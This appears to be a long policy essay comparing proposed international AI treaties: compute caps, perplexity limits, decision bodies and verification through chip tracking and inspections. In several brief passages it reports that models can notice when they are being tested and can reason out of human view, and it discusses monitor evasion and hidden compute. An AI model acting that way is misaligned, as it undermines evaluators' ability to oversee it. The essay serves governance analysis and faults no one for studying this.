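The strictest proposed ban sets a training compute threshold a thousand times lower than the loosest. Some models that anyone could download in 2025 already exceed the lowest threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Their agreement would prohibit anyone from training another model on that scale.

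A ban on training runs above 10²⁷ operations might not have stopped much so far. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had assumed they took far more. Under *A Narrow Path* or Aguirre's plan, these models would at most have needed a licence.

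Proposed thresholds have risen sharply in a short time. Scholefield and colleagues report that the treaty Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed in 2023 set its threshold at 10²¹ operations, a millionth of the threshold for the ban that Miotti and different co-authors proposed in 2025. The two thresholds were meant to serve slightly different purposes.

Researchers also disagree about which computation should count toward a limit. Some would include only pretraining, while others would add later training and even the computation a model uses to answer questions. MIRI's separate limit of 10²³ for further training of existing models would prevent a developer from downloading a model like DeepSeek-R1 and training it much further. The developer could add only about 2.5% to the computation used to train the original.

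Unlike a cap on the total operations used in training, a limit on a data centre's speed restricts how quickly it can finish a training run and how many copies of a finished model it can run at once, perhaps as researchers. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second by MIRI's figures, so the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* is equivalent to roughly 10,000 such chips. Hardware running at that speed would take a little over three years (10⁸ seconds) to reach the 10²⁷ operations at which the same plan bans training. In 100 days it could perform only about 8.6 × 10²⁵, so in practice the speed limit would stop a developer long before the cap on the total did.

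The chips used to train AI models also run chatbots for customers. A limit on computing speed in every data centre would therefore restrict a popular, harmless chatbot. If the limit exempted such services, companies could evade it by disguising training as serving customers.

### How better algorithms wear down a cap

A fixed compute cap allows more capable AI systems as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor *r* each year, after *t* years a fixed cap *C* allows a system that would have needed *C* × *r*ᵗ at the start. To keep the permitted ability constant, the cap has to fall to *C* ÷ *r*ᵗ.

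Scher and colleagues assume that *r* is 3. After three years, a cap of 10²⁴ operations would allow a model as capable as one that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations when the agreement began. To prevent this, the coalition would have to lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10²² by then. At that rate, the cap would reach 10²² about 4.2 years after the agreement began.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which predates most of the progress in reasoning models. The answer changes a great deal with the rate:

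| Yearly fall in the compute needed | What a fixed cap of 10²⁴ allows after three years, in starting terms | Cap that holds ability constant after three years | Years until that cap reaches 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.25 × 10²³ | 6.6 |
| Threefold | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.2 |
| Fivefold | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²¹ | 2.9 |
| Tenfold | 10²⁷ | 10²¹ | 2.0 |

At the tenfold rate, the strictest cap in the published proposals would become as permissive as the loosest within three years. Anthropic's disclosure that it reached the frontier with less computation than people expected is a reason to suspect that the true rate has recently been higher than threefold, but the disclosure does not include a rate. Epoch AI estimates one by comparing the rise in its capability index with the growth in training compute and attributing whatever compute doesn't explain to better software.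 The estimate therefore depends on an index with an arbitrary scale. Software progress would probably slow under a treaty, because researchers could no longer test their ideas in large training runs.

MIRI's draft would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, enough to complete a training run at today's cap in about two years. Even if progress continues at only the threefold rate, after three years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in four weeks.

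This is why MIRI pairs its cap with limits on research. If those limits cut the yearly fall from threefold to 1.3-fold, the cap would take about 17.5 years to reach 10²². Nobody knows whether the limits could slow the fall that much, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of research bans to future work.

MIRI's proposal would detect some banned research through the training runs it leads to. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would be legal only if they used methods on an approved list. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method, they would have evidence of banned research. However, inspections would miss ideas tested only on smaller runs, which need no approval.

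### Perplexity

OpenAI's proposed yardstick measures the model rather than the computation used to produce it, so it would not become less effective in this way. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. To score it, evaluators take a text it has not seen and record the probability *p* it assigned to each actual next token. The average of −log *p* over the text is the *log-perplexity*, also called the pretraining loss. A lower score is better.

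OpenAI scores its models on a fixed sample of company code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (lower is better). If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 gave the right token a geometric average probability of about 40%. OpenAI's models began solving long-open problems in mathematics at a score of about 0.76, or about 47%.

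In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that better prediction is the main source of new abilities. A limit based on prediction would work the same way whether people or AI systems had done the research. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores of around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

Pachocki also concedes several weaknesses, quoted in Mint's *Explained*. Companies test on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. No model could predict a text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Near that score, tiny improvements would correspond to large gains in ability, so errors would matter most there and measurements would have to be most precise.

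Companies can compare their models if they cooperate. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's sample and reported a score of 0.819, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The two companies also divide text into tokens in the same way, but most of their rivals do not. Microsoft suggested measuring bits per byte of text instead, since a byte is the same for everyone.

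Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which it published its own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures. But Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

The most serious problem with a limit on loss is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one.

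Loss is also easy to manipulate. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, explains that a developer could adjust its training to make the score look worse without making the model less capable. This would cost almost nothing. Cheating on an ordinary benchmark is harder because the company needs a high score, whereas here it would want a bad one.

A limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Anthropic's automated misalignment score falls as its pretrained models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that larger models are also better at noticing when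 someone is testing them, so part of the improvement may not be real.

Kaplan also concedes to OpenAI that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down where people can read it. Both ways of making models more capable therefore carry a risk, and a limit on one would push developers towards the other.

The two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Pachocki acknowledged that loss doesn't reflect later training and proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would keep tracking loss and also measure a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The evidence supports using several measures. As Mowshowitz points out, the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a limit on loss alone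 would have missed most of the company's progress in that time. Loss has been falling quickly since.

### How much of the research AI does

Many people want these limits mainly to prevent uncontrolled recursive self-improvement, so measuring that directly might seem simpler. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three indicators: how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee them, and how a company divides its computing power.

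AI's share of the work is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. Suppose AI takes over 80% of a project and does its part instantly. If the other 20% takes as long as before, the whole project goes five times faster. If AI does its 80% only twice as fast as people did, the speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 2), or about 1.7 times. A limit on AI's share would treat these two cases alike. Limiting the speed-up directly would distinguish them, but it would require estimating how long the research would have taken without AI, which nobody can observe.

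In November, METR tried to make that kind of estimate as an outsider. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was accelerating the company's work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. If evaluators invited by a company cannot settle the question, two rival governments would struggle to agree on a number.

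During Dario Amodei's waiting period, a company may not use a new model to build the next one, so officials would count days instead of estimating a speed-up. Someone would still have to decide which work must wait. Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety research from its own 14-day rule. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter from Tech Trenches, objects that the company itself draws the line between that research and capabilities research.

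### How wide to draw the definition

The line between safety and capabilities research is hard to draw because the same experiment can serve both. A better way to train a model to follow instructions could make it safer and also more useful as a researcher. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define what a limit on the computing power companies use to improve AI should cover. They want a definition that reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to apply. They also want cuts to the computing it covers to slow progress substantially, even if companies relabel their work to escape the limit.

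The simplest definition that meets these requirements covers everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield would rather exempt some safety research, product development and outside access to models, partly so that companies can use their remaining chips to make AI safer. They accept that their definition will include some harmless work, because they consider that a smaller mistake than allowing dangerous work. If the exemptions caused too many disputes, they would drop the ones for narrow safety research and narrow products.

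People who doubt that ASI is near would worry more about an agreement that limits too much than one that limits too little. To them, a ban on more efficient training methods would delay better medical software and cheaper translation to prevent a remote danger. If a treaty covered all machine learning above a certain size, a hospital training a large model on X-rays might need permission from an international body. A narrower treaty, such as one limited to fully autonomous research, would allow this work but be easy to get around.

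Writing about American law, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest avoiding part of the problem by regulating the few large companies that develop the most powerful systems, whatever methods they use. The rules would not apply to universities, hospitals or small firms, and nobody would have to define a dangerous algorithm in advance. A treaty could do the same while only a few companies can afford frontier training. But if the computation needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about four years. A small firm could do that training in a year with 32 H100 chips, which cost about a million dollars in 2025.

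## Who would decide to tighten the limits

Better algorithms let developers train more capable models under a fixed compute cap, so someone has to keep lowering it. Scholefield and colleagues cite Heim and Koessler, who would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as MIRI's drafters assume, each two-month revision would have to lower the cap by about a sixth to keep up.

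Governments can't ratify a treaty every two months. An amendment normally binds only the countries that accept it, and many of them need a vote in parliament first. Some treaties therefore include a quicker procedure for details. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds vote can deepen the cuts in a chemical that the treaty already covers, and the new figure binds every member, even those that voted against it, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment. The Chemical Weapons Convention also makes technical changes easier to make than amendments. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never amended it and rely on a review conference every five years, where they decide by consensus.

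The details of an AI agreement would include how much training compute is legal, how many chips people may keep unmonitored and which research topics are banned. Whoever can change these details can make the agreement much broader or narrower without amending its main text.

### Two governments and a technical body

MIRI's draft agreement has the most complete rules on who decides. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, sets policy and approves the budget. A technical body does the daily work under a Director-General, whom the Council appoints for four years and can recall. The technical body proposes changes to thresholds and definitions, and either the United States or China can veto them.

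If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the limits on training, chip clusters or research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The technical body can also order a pause in a training run, or a class of runs, if monitoring reveals worrying abilities. It tests models trained within the limits to see whether the limits are still low enough.

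The Council can amend the main text by consensus, and its amendments take effect without ratification. Other members have no vote, but they can suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years. The Council also has to explain its own proposals to them.

Scher and colleagues like the consensus rule because it stops either government from weakening the agreement alone under short-term pressure. But it also stops either from tightening the agreement alone, except through the Director-General's thirty-day power. In a deadlock the cap would stay the same, and an unchanged cap allows more capable AI every year. A government that wanted faster progress could therefore get some of it by refusing to agree to any change.

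Short-notice inspections also need the consent of both governments, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Negotiators could use a similar default for AI, keeping an emergency limit in force until both governments agreed to lift it, but each would then give up a veto it might badly want.

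A country could leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses almost the same words but requires only 90 days' notice. During those twelve months, the departing country would have to place its larger chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under Council-approved control or permanently disable them. It would still be subject to protective actions after it left.

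This would deter a small country, but the United States and China seem less likely to comply. The draft doesn't specify whether a departing Council member can still vote on what happens to its own chips. The drafters mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each government permanently shut down the other's clusters. Those would strongly discourage leaving, but either government might also be tempted to use them in an unrelated dispute.

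### Safety institutes that can call for a pause

Scholefield and colleagues give the main decisions to testers. Their *Conditional AI Safety Treaty* relies on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to evaluate advanced models. It would work like this:

1. The institutes set a compute threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it when they think necessary. They may add other measures of risk.
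2. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold has to accept audits. The institutes or other public bodies test the model at intervals during its development, and accredited private auditors can check the company's security and management.
3. If the institutes determine that the model poses an unacceptable risk, member states ensure that its development is paused. The risk may come from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use.

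A pause therefore requires a finding of unacceptable risk, and crossing the compute threshold is not enough by itself. Unlike some earlier proposals, the treaty has no exemption for an international laboratory.

Under this design, experts could lower the threshold quickly, without waiting for diplomats. But the wording leaves unclear what happens when the institutes can't tell whether a model poses an unacceptable risk, which may often be the case with current tests. The institutes "should be convinced" that it does not, yet the pause follows only if they decide that it does. If doubt were enough to require a pause, the treaty would come close to prohibiting the most capable models. If it weren't, a developer could benefit from a model that was hard to evaluate.

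Scholefield and colleagues describe the network of institutes as having the authority to pause development, but they leave enforcement to each state, so a government that disliked a finding could ignore it. They don't define unacceptable risk, explain what happens when two institutes disagree, or set conditions for ending a pause. They think the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective, but the international network that governments agreed to form in 2024 did not include a Chinese institute.

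### Regular meetings and emergency ones

The compute-cap treaty that Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted in 2023 provides for an annual conference to review the cap but sets no voting rule for it. Members would later create an agency that would adjust the thresholds itself, and it is unclear whether the conference would still have a say after that.

The same treaty would require each country to prepare and regularly test an emergency plan for halting a dangerous training run or cutting off access to a dangerous model. A government that had practised this could act without waiting for a decision from Geneva. It could also set stricter rules at home at any time. The treaty would be easy to start because it would enter into force after only two ratifications, but the first two members might have no frontier developers. Members could leave on six months' notice and would not have to give up their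 chips.

The institution in the Call for Control would have a wider membership but much vaguer powers. In the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, its only stated power to respond to events is to convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Governments would still have to negotiate the details, including any duty to test models, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out.

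Governments can meet without agreeing on anything, but the authority to call a meeting still has some value. It could prevent a government from keeping quiet about a dangerous model on its territory, and it would save days of argument about where to discuss the model.

### An agency that controls access to chips

The usual model for such an institution is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. To enforce these standards, members of a separate Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not meet them.

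The agency could then broaden the rules by raising its standards. If it began to require an outside risk assessment before every large training run, a country that wanted to keep buying chips would have to adopt the new rule, even without signing a new treaty. A country that refused would lose access but could regain it later by complying. Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because they go out of date quickly, so the threat to withhold the next generation would remain effective.

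Belfield expects the system to develop slowly. Safety institutes would start by testing models and comparing results, and governments would harmonise their rules at summits. Monitoring would follow, then trial inspections of data centres. Meanwhile, chip exporters would build a registry to track each advanced chip, which could begin with reports from just six companies. The IAEA also started small, with safeguards that covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and it did not have a model agreement on inspections until about thirteen years after its founding.

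An AI agency with the IAEA's double mandate would promote frontier AI as well as police it. That would suit supporters of pacing better than supporters of a prohibition. Belfield also thinks China would probably not be a member, because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to chip export controls and American fears of espionage. Countries that import many chips but have weak AI rules, such as Saudi Arabia, might resent the arrangement as a division of the world into countries allowed to develop powerful AI and countries that are not. Belfield replies that export controls already divide the world this way, and that China at least would gain a way to get them relaxed.

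### How the designs compare

| Design | Who votes | What triggers a change | How fast it can happen | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | The United States and China, by consensus | A security risk, or a proposal from the technical body or Council | At once for 30 days, then only with Council approval | Either government |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Safety institutes, under no stated voting rule | The institutes' own review, or a finding of unacceptable risk | No deadline stated | Nobody formally; in practice, the developer's government |
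| 2023 compute-cap treaty | Probably member states, later an agency; no voting rule stated | A review at least once a year | Up to a year | Not stated |
| Institution in the Call for Control | Not stated | A model crosses a capability threshold | Not stated | Not stated |
| AI agency with a chip agreement | Not stated | The agency raises its standards | Probably years at first | Not stated; in practice, countries that make chips |

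### If a model could automate AI research

Suppose governments had added a threshold for automated AI research to each of these agreements, and a new American model crossed it by doing nearly all the work needed to build its successor. MIRI's cap is meant to prevent such a model, so for MIRI's agreement, suppose also that better algorithms produced the model in a training run that was still legal.

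| Design | First week | First month | First year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | The technical body can pause similar training runs, and the Director-General can tighten the limits | The tighter limits lapse after 30 days unless both governments approve them | The two governments can make the limits permanent; a country that gave notice at the start can leave |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | The institutes test the model; if they find the risk unacceptable, Washington should ensure a pause. No deadline stated | The institutes can lower the compute threshold | The pause may continue; how it ends is not stated |
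| 2023 compute-cap treaty | Washington can use its emergency plan and warn others by hotline | Any member can tighten its own rules | Members meet in Geneva; how they decide is not stated |
| Institution in the Call for Control | It convenes states; who confirms the crossing, and by when, is not stated | States talk; their powers are not stated | The institution may set new standards; whether they bind anyone is not stated |
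| AI agency with a chip agreement | American regulators may be able to stop the model's release | Institutes compare their results | The agency may raise its standards, and exporters may stop selling chips to countries that refuse them |

Only MIRI's draft sets a deadline measured in days, and even then the outcome depends on what the American government wants. If it believed that the company could control the model and that China was close behind, it could refuse to extend the emergency limits, which would then lapse on day 31. The draft doesn't specify whether the Director-General could impose them again. The order to pause training could last longer, but the American government can veto the technical body's decisions, and it isn't clear whether that veto also applies during the first thirty days.

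The pause order also covers only training, and the company would already have a finished model that could do research. Using the model that way might break the separate ban on restricted research, but the American government would have to enforce that ban against its own company.

Under the 2023 treaty, if the model crossed the threshold just after a Geneva conference, the next one could be almost a year away. A government that immediately gave notice of withdrawal would be out of the treaty after six months and would not have to attend. The treaty also bans human-level AI regardless of computing power, so its members could argue that this model was already illegal. The company would presumably answer that a system that is good at AI research is not human-level at everything else.

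The chip agreement would be little use in this case, because the United States is one of the countries that would have to stop selling. If the model were Chinese, China would probably be outside the agreement and already short of American chips. The threat to stop sales works best on countries that import their chips, and those countries are less likely to build such a model first. The agreement could still matter if a company tried to move its work to a country with weaker rules.

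### Speed and legitimacy

The designs with wide membership are slow partly because many countries have to agree. The talks on autonomous weapons show how slow agreement can be when every member has a veto. After the talks ended in November with an agreement to continue discussions for two more years, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

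Majority voting is quicker, but it can't make the countries that lose the vote cooperate. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that on 25 November a UN committee approved a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military uses of AI. The vote was 79 to 57, after objections from the United States and the European Union. Fewer than half of the UN's 193 members voted for a resolution about holding discussions, though some opponents may have disliked the text rather than the idea. A UN body with the power to stop a training run would ask far more of its members.

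A council of two avoids that problem but lets two countries set the rules for the rest. The opinion piece in The Tribune warned that the US-China dialogue could grow into "an effort to set rules for everyone else". It urged India to help define an AI incident and a capability threshold now, before the US and China settle the terms and present them to the world as already decided. The objection is much stronger against MIRI's Council, which could rewrite the duties of every member, than against the dialogue, which has no power over other countries.

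Scher and colleagues reply that the Council reflects who leads in AI, and that an agreement is more responsive when fewer governments have to approve a change. The Council could add members as needed and invite other countries into its discussions. Scher and colleagues also expect other powerful countries to join only if the terms suit them, so those countries could bargain for seats at the start.

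This is a good answer for emergencies, when a long debate could be dangerous. It is less convincing for permanent changes, which could wait for a wider vote. It also doesn't account for the possibility that the two governments agree to loosen the limits. If both decided that they could safely build superintelligence, they could lift the cap together, and every other country would share the risk without a vote. The Tribune's piece suggests that commercial rivalry might limit such collusion, but rivalry could also lead both governments to abandon the cap.

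Negotiators could divide the power between a small council, which could impose temporary limits within days, and the full membership, which would have to confirm any permanent change. The Montreal Protocol requires a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest, so neither group can outvote the other. The United States and China would almost certainly insist on keeping their vetoes as well. Requiring a vote of the members on top of those vetoes would make it harder to tighten the limits permanently, but also harder to lift them.

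The Netherlands and Taiwan have more bargaining power than their size suggests, because of their place in the chip supply chain. MIRI's draft suggests that Taiwan could follow the rules without formally joining, through a side arrangement like the one it has for nuclear inspections. Both would do well to settle their role in decisions before accepting the rules. Under the draft, a member would have to give up its chipmaking equipment to leave.

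## What can be verified at each step

A council that could lower a compute cap overnight would still have to check whether anyone was obeying it. Rivals can check some limits much more easily than others, and the limits that governments sign most readily are often the hardest to check.

The 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons would be hard to verify. To confirm that no Chinese AI system could take the decision to launch, an American inspector would have to read the software in China's nuclear command network, which Beijing would be very unlikely to allow. Even after an inspection, technicians could load a different version. A ban on models copying themselves and a capability threshold are both somewhat easier to check, because evaluators can test for the behaviour or capability. But the evaluators need access to the model, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

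A large training run leaves far more evidence. It needs thousands of scarce chips, a building to house them and as much electricity as a town. A foreign government can photograph the building by satellite and ask chip manufacturers how many chips they made, even if it can't see what the chips are computing.

### The Oxford findings, a year later

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) asked which agreements states could already verify and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

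| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the giver can tolerate some misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Detecting computing emergencies and responding to them | No | Maybe |
| Rules on what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

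The report finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, and could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they worked at it. It also finds that some agreements would remain difficult to verify for both technical and political reasons, above all detailed rules for mobile devices with sensitive uses, such as weapons. It concludes that research and policy work done now would make later agreements cheaper and less risky to verify.

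The last two rows of the table matter most for the order of agreements. Neither rule was verifiable in 2025, and only the one on data centres is likely to become verifiable. Governments that tried to learn verification on military red lines before moving on to training runs would be starting with the harder problem.

Two papers from 2026 cast some doubt on the first finding. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three jobs: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They expect finding hidden chips to fail first as dangerous models come to need less computing power, while the other two jobs remain feasible. The Oxford scheme would show what declared data centres compute, but it relies on states' own satellites and intelligence agencies to find undeclared ones.

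In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. They include cryptographic proof of what a training run did and chips that count their own operations. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would be another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. Harack and colleagues expected similar delays, so they preferred equipment outside the chip, for example on network cables. They thought engineers might design and install it in as little as several months, but they left open how hard it would be to use on a large scale.

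### Counting chips and finding data centres

Chip production records are the natural place to start because few companies make the parts. Three firms produce all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of MIRI's draft agreement, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories make the main processors. Inspectors at those factories could log every new chip. The records already exist, but no international body has a right to see them.

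Chips are harder to follow once they are sold, because many pass through distributors and small resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten checks that the US government could introduce within about a year. It rates paperwork as the least effective because smugglers can forge it. Two new methods look better. In one, an auditor asks an owner at short notice to send back a particular chip. In the other, trusted servers measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that answers within four milliseconds can be at most 600 kilometres away. This method can't locate a chip that is still in a crate.

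Avellar and Grunewald see American export controls as a chance to test methods for a later treaty. But China is the main target of those controls, and Beijing might not trust a tracking system that Washington designed to keep chips out of China.

The next step is for countries to declare their chips. Under MIRI's draft, each country would register its chip clusters, update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, so a government could not write chips off as scrap and then hide them. Governments could start making declarations immediately, but these would be of little use without a way to detect false ones.

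Satellites and electricity records are useful for detecting data centres above a certain size. The table below combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of how a data centre looks from outside with MIRI's figures for how fast it could train a model.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | What gives it away | Time to reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Sheer size, substations, waste heat | 3 hours |
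| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment that is unusual on so small a building | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Very little; hospitals and hotels have similar chillers | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing outside; it fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months |

In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Electricity records could raise false alarms, because cryptocurrency mines and smelters also draw a large, steady load. Ansari found no published study of how often this would happen.

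The row for 1,000 chips is the worrying one because a site of that size is hard to spot, yet it could train a model at the proposed cap in under two weeks and one ten times larger in about four months.

Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undetected clusters of even 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owners are trying to hide them. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest are probably traceable too, which leaves perhaps a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred sites of 10,000. That figure is an upper bound on how many chips could be hidden, not evidence that anyone has hidden any. Intelligence agencies may also see more than researchers using public sources.

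### The 16-chip limit

MIRI's draft would set a strict limit of 16 H100s per cluster outside monitored sites. Any larger cluster would have to move to a monitored site or accept monitoring in place. Chips would count as one cluster if they shared a building or a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second, which is well beyond household internet speeds.

Scher and colleagues chose the limit of sixteen H100s as a compromise, because a lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. The chips would need about a week to reach the level at which monitoring of training starts under the draft. The version Scher described in the 2025 talk set the limit at eight.

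Even a limit of 16 chips would take time to enforce. The main text gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit. Under the appendix's more realistic schedule, the authorities would register sites above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but would have two years to register the smallest.

The limit would also leave enough computing power for a good deal of forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations took fewer than eight H100s to develop, or around 10²¹ operations. By the draft's figures, 16 chips could perform that many operations in about 18 hours. Many ideas don't work at full scale, though, and researchers would still need far more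 chips to find out which ones do.

### Inspectors, chip monitoring and whistleblowers

Arms control has used inspectors for decades, but inspectors can be fooled. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme included dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, standing in for machines that were already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors therefore need to count the equipment and confirm that it runs.

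They also need to know what it is running. There are several ways to find out, none of them ready for a treaty:

- **Slower connections.** Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. If inspectors limited the bandwidth between groups of chips, a large training run would become very inefficient. Better methods of training across distant sites would weaken this check.
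- **Repeating the work.** The owner declares what the chips did, and inspectors rerun a small part of it elsewhere to see whether the results match.
- **Outside measurements.** Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95% accuracy. The owners were cooperating, though, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an owner who disguises the work.
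- **Meters inside the chip.** These would give the most detail, but no working prototype exists.

The Oxford report's preferred scheme would let a company prove it had obeyed the rules without revealing its secrets. Verified equipment would record short digital fingerprints of the data and code in use. The company would later send the originals to a neutral data centre that both governments had built and inspected. Computers there would confirm that the originals matched the fingerprints, run the agreed tests and release only the results. Some leading chips already have security features that could produce the fingerprints, but nobody has built such a data centre.

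Engineers have started testing some verification methods. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot of the rerunning method on a rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. A rack is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips, but these trials should show which methods can withstand an attack.

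Until better verification methods are ready, inspectors can have the chips switched off. MIRI's draft requires this wherever the available checks can't provide enough assurance. This works today, but it stops any useful services the chips were running.

Interviews and whistleblowers also work today, and they are among the few methods that might expose a secret project. Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 ways to verify limits on research and ranks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work as the best against hidden projects. Governments could offer asylum to informants' families and rewards to the informants themselves. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. But whistleblowing depends on a project having staff who can report it, and if AI systems come to do most of the research, a hidden data centre could make progress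 with only a few people.

### Would inspectors be enough?

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety propose "Whole-Lab Inspection", which they think governments could use to verify a slowdown now. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of how the chips are used. Most of these companies already log their experiments and record employees' screens. Inspectors could use AI to search the records, examine the jobs that used the most computing power, and question staff.

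The main advantage of human inspectors is that they could enforce rules that chip meters could not, such as a limit on how long AI agents may do research unsupervised. Inspectors would see an experiment's purpose as well as how many operations it took.

One objection is that each country would be giving its rival the secrets of its best companies. Choussat and Khoja reply that these secrets are already leaking. Employees change jobs and discuss breakthroughs on company messaging systems, and foreign governments can bribe insiders or break in. To find hidden projects, they would compare chipmakers' sales records with the chips at declared sites, then check satellite images and electricity use.

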